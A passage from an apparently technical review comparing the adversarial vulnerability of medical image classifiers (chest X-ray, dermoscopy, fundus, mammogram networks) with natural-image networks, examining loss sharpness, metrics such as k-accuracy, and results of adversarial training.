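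These experiments mostly compare ordinary networks with specially trained ones. Curvature could explain the claimed medical gap only if it differed between undefended medical and natural-image networks. The difference between FGSM and PGD results gives only a rough indication of curvature. It was large for Ma and colleagues' dermoscopy network at 1/255 and for the undefended CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, but these perturbation sizes are too different to tell which network's loss was more curved.

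### Does excess capacity make the loss sharp?

Ma and colleagues write that a sharp loss usually comes from using an over-complex network on a simple task, and they cite Mądry and colleagues, whose paper contains no such finding. In their section on network size, Mądry and colleagues report that "capacity alone helps". With ordinary training, larger networks were more robust to one-step attacks, especially when the perturbations were small.

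The figures for CIFAR-10 fit that statement. With perturbations of up to eight grey levels, a ResNet with standard training kept 27.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0.8% under 20-step PGD. A version with layers ten times as wide kept 32.7% and 3.5%. The differences are small, but they go against the claim that Ma and colleagues cite the paper to support.

Mądry and colleagues report that attacks raise the loss much further in ordinarily trained networks than in adversarially trained ones. This comparison is between training methods, so it doesn't show whether network size affects the sharpness of the loss landscape.

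In 2022, Wasserman repeated the mistake of crediting Mądry and colleagues with tracing sharpness to overparameterization. Wasserman also wrote that the medical networks had "significantly sharper" landscapes and treated this as key to concluding that they are more vulnerable. The original plots include no significance test.

### Sharpness in the weights

Many papers instead use "sharpness" to mean how much the loss rises when the network's weights change and the images stay the same. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) measures it by searching for the small weight change that raises the loss most. Like a plot of the loss around an image, this measure combines slope and curvature, but it describes how the loss varies with the weights rather than with the image.

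Sharpness with respect to the weights is different from sharpness with respect to the input image. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. The loss around every image therefore stays exactly the same, but the network's sensitivity to a weight change of a given size changes.

Researchers mostly study sharpness in the weights because it may predict how well a network handles new data. *Do Sharpness-based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?* (2024) tests training methods that look for weights in flat regions of the loss landscape. Its results cover accuracy on new medical images, but not how the networks respond to small pixel changes. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), which also studies weights, is a useful model for reporting because it gives three numerical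 measures of sharpness alongside its landscape plots.

### Measurements on medical networks

Few studies measure the loss around medical images, and recent ones that include a natural-image control are hard to find. The most useful is *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021), which plots how the loss of ResNet-50s trained on chest X-rays changes as each image is moved along an adversarial direction and a random one. Its numerical estimate of the steepest slope was larger for the ordinary network than for the adversarially trained one. The main text doesn't compare these networks with natural-image networks, so it can't show whether medical loss landscapes are unusually sharp.

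It does, however, provide evidence against blaming sharpness on network size. Both networks were ResNet-50s trained on the same X-rays, so they were equally oversized for the task, yet adversarial training smoothed the loss. In the version with separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, switching between the two sets changed the loss surface dramatically, even though the convolutional weights stayed the same.

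## Which studies find comparable or lower vulnerability?

Most studies in this dispute aim to show that attacks on medical classifiers work, so evidence that some classifiers resist attacks well tends to appear as a side result. As discussed earlier, the same ResNets in Rodriguez's dissertation did about equally well on OCT images and four-class CIFAR-10 under the same budget, and some of Konz and Mazurowski's skin-lesion networks came close to their natural-image networks in robustness. The other relevant studies have no natural-image network for comparison, so they can't directly show comparable vulnerability, but they can show whether medical networks generally fail at budgets as small as the ones that fooled Ma and colleagues' networks.

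### Seven chest X-ray networks

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues challenge the earlier results most directly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), which they presented at the SafeAI workshop at the 2023 AAAI conference. They conclude that robustness depends on the dataset, the architecture and the metric, and that "some models are actually resilient against adversarial attacks".

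They tested six DenseNet-121s (121-layer networks, most of them from a public library) and one ResNet. Five of the DenseNets were each trained on a different chest X-ray collection. The sixth DenseNet and the ResNet were trained on three collections combined: the NIH collection that Ma and colleagues used (112,000 X-rays), CheXpert (224,000) and PadChest (160,000). All seven are multi-label classifiers, which score each of 18 findings separately because one X-ray can show several diseases. Their average AUC was above 0.79. The main attack was PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255, run on 5,120 images from each collection.

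Ghamizi and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy suits these networks badly, because diseases overlap and radiologists disagree about them. They use k-accuracy instead. Let Tₖ be the k findings with the highest true labels, and Pₖ the k findings to which the network gives the highest scores. Then

k-accuracy = (number of findings in both Tₖ and Pₖ) / k

If an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung and a nodule, and the network gives its three highest scores to an enlarged heart, fluid and a mass, the network's 3-accuracy on that image is 2/3. The k-robust accuracy is the average k-accuracy after an attack. Choosing k of the 18 findings at random would score k/18 on average, or 5.6% for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3.

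The table gives k-robust accuracy in per cent for the six DenseNets on NIH images. The "transferred" columns give the range for attacks computed on the other five networks. The "unlikely findings" columns show results for a targeted version of PGD that pushes each image towards findings that rarely occur with the network's original top answer.

| Training data | k=1, direct | k=1, transferred | k=1, unlikely findings | k=3, direct | k=3, transferred | k=3, unlikely findings |
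|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8 | 15.7–15.8 | 2.7 | 21.4 | 21.6–21.8 | 12.4 |
| CheXpert | 1.6 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 6.1–6.4 | 8.2 |
| PadChest | 8.3 | 9.0–10.0 | 0.2 | 34.9 | 34.9–35.4 | 16.5 |
| MIMIC | 8.2 | 8.0–8.5 | 0.7 | 27.9 | 27.0–27.5 | 1.8 |
| RSNA | 8.1 | 7.1–7.3 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 26.1–27.6 | 0.0 |
| Combined | 4.8 | 2.3–2.5 | 3.0 | 32.1 | 36.1–36.8 | 11.1 |

The results also varied with the test images. The NIH-trained network had a 1-robust accuracy of 34.4% on CheXpert images but 3.3% on PadChest images. The PadChest-trained network had the highest score in the study, a 3-robust accuracy of 53.6% on PadChest images. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude from these results that earlier reports of a 100% success rate for attacks on chest X-rays are "far from true".

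### What these scores measure

Most of the top-1 accuracies are very low, and several are close to or below chance. The attack towards unlikely findings reduced top-1 accuracy to 3% or less on all six networks. The main, untargeted attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much, so it was weaker than it could have been.

The results for transferred attacks are stranger, because these attacks normally do much less damage than direct ones. Bortsova and colleagues found that differences in training data weaken them considerably. Yet attacks computed on five different networks left the NIH-trained network with almost the same top-1 accuracy, within about eight images out of 5,120. On the network trained with combined data, transferred attacks left only half the top-1 accuracy that a direct attack did. Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks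 and Defenses*, worked on a similar multi-label task with CheXpert images. PGD with a large budget of 0.3 reduced their DenseNet-121's AUC to 0.03, but the same perturbations left three other networks with AUCs of 0.28 to 0.45.

A simple explanation is that the transferred attacks in Ghamizi and colleagues' study had almost no effect, so the "transferred" columns show roughly what each network scores on clean images. Their results at different budgets support this. As the budget rose from 0.5/255 to 4/255, 3-robust accuracy fell from 34.6% to 13%, while 1-robust accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. They don't say which network this was, but the figures fit the one trained on combined data, whose scores under direct attack at 1/255 (32.1% and 4.8%) lie between those values. Its scores under transferred attack, about 36% and 2.4%, are close to what the two trends would give at a budget of zero.

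If that is right, the network has a 1-accuracy of about 2.4% on clean images, which is worse than guessing, despite a respectable AUC. The definition of k-accuracy could explain the low figure. True labels are either 0 or 1, and about 54% of the X-rays in the 5% NIH sample mentioned earlier show no finding. On those images all 18 labels tie at 0, so the "top" true finding is whichever one the sorting routine picks. In one passage, Ghamizi and colleagues describe the metric as a comparison with the network's original prediction. That definition would avoid the ties, but it would make the nearly identical transferred results even harder to explain. A k-accuracy figure for clean images would settle the question, but they do not report one.

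They suggest that top-1 accuracy rose with the budget because 25 steps are too few to search the larger space. The attack's objective may also contribute, because PGD on a multi-label network usually raises the total loss over all findings, which doesn't necessarily change how they rank. Suppose a network gives fluid, the only true finding, a score of 0.9 and the other 17 findings 0.1 each. An attack that lowers fluid to 0.85 and raises the others to 0.8 increases the total loss from about 2 to about 28 and produces 17 false alarms. Fluid still has the highest score, so top-1 accuracy remains 100%.

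The study is good evidence that chest X-ray networks can rank very differently when the metric or the test images change, but weak evidence that any of them resists attack.

### The flaws in 16 earlier studies

Ghamizi and colleagues also reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers, including those by Finlayson, Ma, Asgari Taghanaki and their colleagues. They list these problems:

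- All 16 used a single chest X-ray dataset, and nine used a single architecture.
- Nine tested only two-class networks, which Ghamizi and colleagues say makes classifiers look more robust than they are.
- Only five considered an attacker without full access to the network.
- Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, such as PGD, but with very few steps and limited budgets.
- Only two tested a strong defence. Five others tested weak or broken ones.
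- They measured success with accuracy and similar scores, which ignore how diseases overlap and how harmful each error would be.

The first of these is a good reason not to generalise from any one study. But several of the others imply that the earlier studies underestimated how easily attacks succeed, so correcting those studies would make medical networks look more fragile.

In their review, Ghamizi and colleagues also misreport a result from Ma and colleagues' study. They write that vulnerability "seems to decrease" as the number of labels grows, but the published table shows the reverse. At a perturbation size of 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM was 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Under PGD it was 0.56%, 0.30% and 0.08%. The misreading also contradicts Ghamizi and colleagues' own argument that two-class tests overestimate robustness.

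### One perturbation against many labels

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, found what looks like resilience in another multi-label network, CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 that scores 14 chest diseases. They also attacked published diagnostic models for melanoma and diabetic retinopathy. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD.

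| Network | Clean | 2/255, 1 step | 4/255, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 87.5 | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| Retinopathy | 89.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| CheXNet | 86.5 | 64.1 | 45.5 |

The attack changed 43.2% of CheXNet's answers, a figure that appears to count each of the 14 answers per X-ray separately, or about six changed answers per X-ray. CheXNet did not resist the attack, because its AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.308, which means it tended to give healthy images higher disease scores than diseased ones.

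Xu and colleagues say a multi-label classifier is harder to attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues say it is easier. Both can be right, because they define a successful attack differently. With 14 labels, an attacker has 14 chances to change at least one prediction. Changing all 14 is harder, because a single perturbation has to change them all at once. A fair comparison with a single-label ImageNet network would have to specify which of these counts as a successful attack.

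Xu and colleagues also attacked five standard networks on the melanoma task with four-step PGD at 4/255. VGG19 kept 52.8% accuracy, ResNet-50 36.2%, ResNet-101 25.3%, ResNet-152 15.3% and Inception v3 15.8%. All five had clean accuracies between 82% and 86%. Four steps are few, and Xu and colleagues tried no stronger attack on these networks, so the result doesn't establish that VGG19 is far more robust than any network in Ma and colleagues' study. Class imbalance could also explain VGG19's accuracy under attack, if it classified most images as benign with high confidence.

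They conclude from these results that larger networks are less robust. The three ResNets fit that conclusion, but VGG19 doesn't. Even the smaller VGG16 has 138 million parameters by Rao and colleagues' count, over five times as many as ResNet-50. The results are more consistent with an effect of depth than of total size.

### A benchmark close to the ImageNet figures

Dong and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey that attacks are more severe on medical images, but their own benchmark gives it little support. They trained ResNet-18s on Messidor, a set of 1,200 fundus photographs, and on 2,750 dermoscopy images from the ISIC collection. They attacked the undefended networks at several perturbation budgets, starting at 1/255. The table shows the AutoAttack results at 1/255.

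| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 1/255 (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus, 2 classes | 71.3 | 12.8 | 18 |
| Fundus, 4 classes | 50.0 | 6.7 | 13 |
| Dermoscopy, 2 classes | 64.9 | 36.9 | 57 |
| Dermoscopy, 3 classes | 60.0 | 8.5 | 14 |

Carlini and Wagner's measurements for Inception v3 on ImageNet imply that at most about 15% of correctly classified images stay correctly classified after a change of one grey level. Three of the four medical networks are close to that figure, and the fourth, for two-class dermoscopy, is far above it. By contrast, PGD at a nominal 1/255 reduced Ma and colleagues' two-class dermoscopy network to 0.4% accuracy. Two medical networks for similar tasks can therefore differ in vulnerability by more than the supposed gap between medical and natural images.

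This comparison across studies is only rough. Dong and colleagues don't report the class balance, and their networks were not accurate enough to be useful. One of AutoAttack's losses needs at least three classes, so the attack may have been weaker on the two-class tasks. The choice of attack also mattered. On two-class fundus images, accuracy was 21.3% under PGD but only 13.3% under an attack that uses no gradients, which is a sign of gradient masking.

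### Mammograms, transformers and segmentation

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* describes an undefended mammogram network as having "some inherent robustness". The network, a ResNet-50, took 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images, and its accuracy stayed above 50% until the perturbation budget reached 5. The paper doesn't state which distance the budget limits in its experiments, but calls straight-line distance the common choice.

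If the budget does limit straight-line distance and pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 1,048,576 pixels of a grey image by δ moves the image a distance of 1,024 · δ. A budget of 5 then allows a change of 5/1,024 in every pixel, or about 1.2 grey levels. If the network took three colour channels, the figure would be about 0.7. Any attack that stays within that limit per pixel also stays within the straight-line budget. If 20-step PGD found nearly all the possible errors, the median flipping threshold was at least 0.7 to 1.2 grey levels.

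That is three to five times the threshold estimated earlier for Joel and colleagues' mammography network, whose images were a ninth as wide. By the square-root rule, the larger images should have made the network easier to fool. The paper suggests that high resolution makes an attack harder, but doesn't test this by changing the resolution. It also reports no check for gradient masking. On a two-class task, a network that mostly gives one answer could also stay near 50%. Still, this is one of the better hints that fooling an ordinary medical network can take changes of around a full grey level.

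In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, transferred attacks on convolutional networks succeeded on only 52.8% of CheXpert X-rays, the lowest rate for any of its four datasets. The paper suggests that the multi-label task protects the networks. But the same attacks succeeded on 100% of the X-rays when the source and target networks were both vision transformers, so the images were not hard to attack. The result is also doubtful because the networks had no medical training.

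Segmentation networks, which outline a structure instead of naming a disease, fail more gradually. Dong and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. Under the most damaging of three versions of PGD, a budget of 1/255 reduced the overlap from 0.82 to 0.54 for skin lesions and from 0.98 to 0.70 for lungs. A budget of 8/255 reduced it to 0.07 and 0.14, respectively. These figures can't be compared with a classifier's accuracy, because a segmentation network makes a separate decision for every pixel and one perturbation has to change thousands of them. Dong and colleagues did not attack a natural-image segmentation network, and the pathology study that favoured vision transformers compared them only with other pathology networks, so neither study shows whether medical networks are more vulnerable than natural-image ones.

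### Medical networks after adversarial training

Figures for defended networks are easier to find for natural images because of public leaderboards. The defended ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* had 26% to 64% accuracy under perturbations of 4/255. Since 2023, the best CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench have had more than 70% accuracy under perturbations of 8/255, with the help of millions of synthetic training images.

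Defended medical networks appear to do as well as or better than non-medical ones, but differences in class count and image size make the comparison difficult. Mouton and colleagues' networks kept 57% to 74% balanced accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the best of Rodriguez and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept 82% on chest X-rays at ten grey levels. Accuracy means less with few classes, because a network that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced two-class test set under any attack, but only 0.1% on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues also note earlier criticism that AutoAttack's results depend on resolution, and Mouton and colleagues' images were only 32 pixels wide.

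Dong and colleagues' benchmark can be compared more closely with the CIFAR-10 experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, because both teams adversarially trained ResNet-18s and attacked them using 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of eight grey levels.

| Task | Classes | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79.4 | 43.7 | 55 |
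| Fundus | 2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | 74 |
| Fundus | 4 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 64 |
| Dermoscopy | 2 | 61.2 | 35.1 | 57 |
| Dermoscopy | 3 | 52.0 | 22.4 | 43 |

The medical networks kept a similar share of their accuracy to the CIFAR-10 network, and a higher share in three of the four cases. But their clean accuracy was much lower, so they had less accuracy to lose. For example, another form of adversarial training in the same benchmark produced a two-class fundus network with 49.2% accuracy at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was only 55.0%. The low accuracy may reflect the amount of data more than the type of image, since the CIFAR-10 network had 50,000 training images and the fundus networks had 960.

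Rao and colleagues had far more data, and their defended network did much better. They adversarially trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, which has 224,316 X-rays, using PGD with a budget of 4/255. Its AUC on clean images was 0.876, compared with 0.878 for the ordinary network. Under five white-box attacks, apparently at the same budget, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86. This is probably the best result here for a defended network that is also useful on clean images. It can't be compared directly with results on RobustBench, which reports accuracy instead of AUC. The network's AUC also fell sharply once the budget exceeded about 0.03, or eight grey levels.

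Xu and colleagues' results are more mixed. Under a four-step PGD attack at 4/255, their best defences raised accuracy from 0% to 82.8% on melanoma and from 45% to 83.9% on CheXNet's task, but only to 34.0% on retinopathy. They also tested the defended networks on sequences of images with gradually changing blur, noise, rotation, simulated snow and other distortions. For melanoma and retinopathy, one defended version of each network changed its answer between neighbouring images 0.0% of the time, compared with 9.5% and 12.4% for the undefended versions. This stability is suspicious because a network that gives nearly every image the same answer would also achieve it. Reporting the accuracy for each class would show whether that happened.

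*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* reports that the benefit of defence depended heavily on the dataset. Standard adversarial training improved the mammogram network by five points or less at most perturbation budgets. On lung ultrasound, a method that combines adversarial training with altered images kept accuracy above 70% at the largest budget tested, and standard adversarial training did even better. However, the 3,119 ultrasound images came from only 195 videos. If the researchers split them by image rather than by video, nearly identical frames could appear in both the training and test sets and inflate the scores. The budgets can't be compared with RobustBench's 4/255 and 8/255 because the paper doesn't specify the distance metric.

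### Is the diagnostic task itself fragile?

Adversarial training can help separate two possible causes of fragility. Some tasks may make any classifier fragile, while on others a classifier may be fragile only because it was trained in the ordinary way.

Suppose two images have different diagnoses and differ by no more than 2ε at any pixel. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, and a classifier can give it only one diagnosis. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can therefore make any classifier wrong on at least one of the two. If a dataset has many such pairs, no training method can make a classifier both accurate and robust to this attacker. A robust classifier does exist for the images in a dataset without such pairs, although training may not find one that also works on new patients.

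If a defended network stays accurate on new images under a strong attack, that is evidence that its task is not fragile at that perturbation budget. Mouton and colleagues' experiment is the clearest example, because networks with the same architecture, given ordinary training on the same images, had accuracy at or near 0% under attack. The defended networks in that study also generally lost less accuracy on unperturbed images than the matched ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench*, so this loss doesn't suggest that medical tasks are unusually fragile either.

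The effect of adversarial training is even clearer at the perturbation budgets in dispute. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, PGD at 1/255 reduced the accuracy of the undefended fundus and dermoscopy networks by 26 to 51 points. After adversarial training, the same attack reduced it by only one to four points. The defended networks had mediocre accuracy even before the attack, but what they had learned about the diseases depended little on changes of one grey level.

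A failed defence proves much less. Xu and colleagues' retinopathy network may have reached only 34.0% because the task is fragile at 4/255, or because their training method worked badly. Some diagnoses could be fragile at that budget. If a lesion is no more than four grey levels darker than the tissue around it, an attacker can brighten it until it disappears, and no classifier can recover it from the image. Measuring the contrast of the faintest lesions that decide a diagnosis would show the budget at which this starts.
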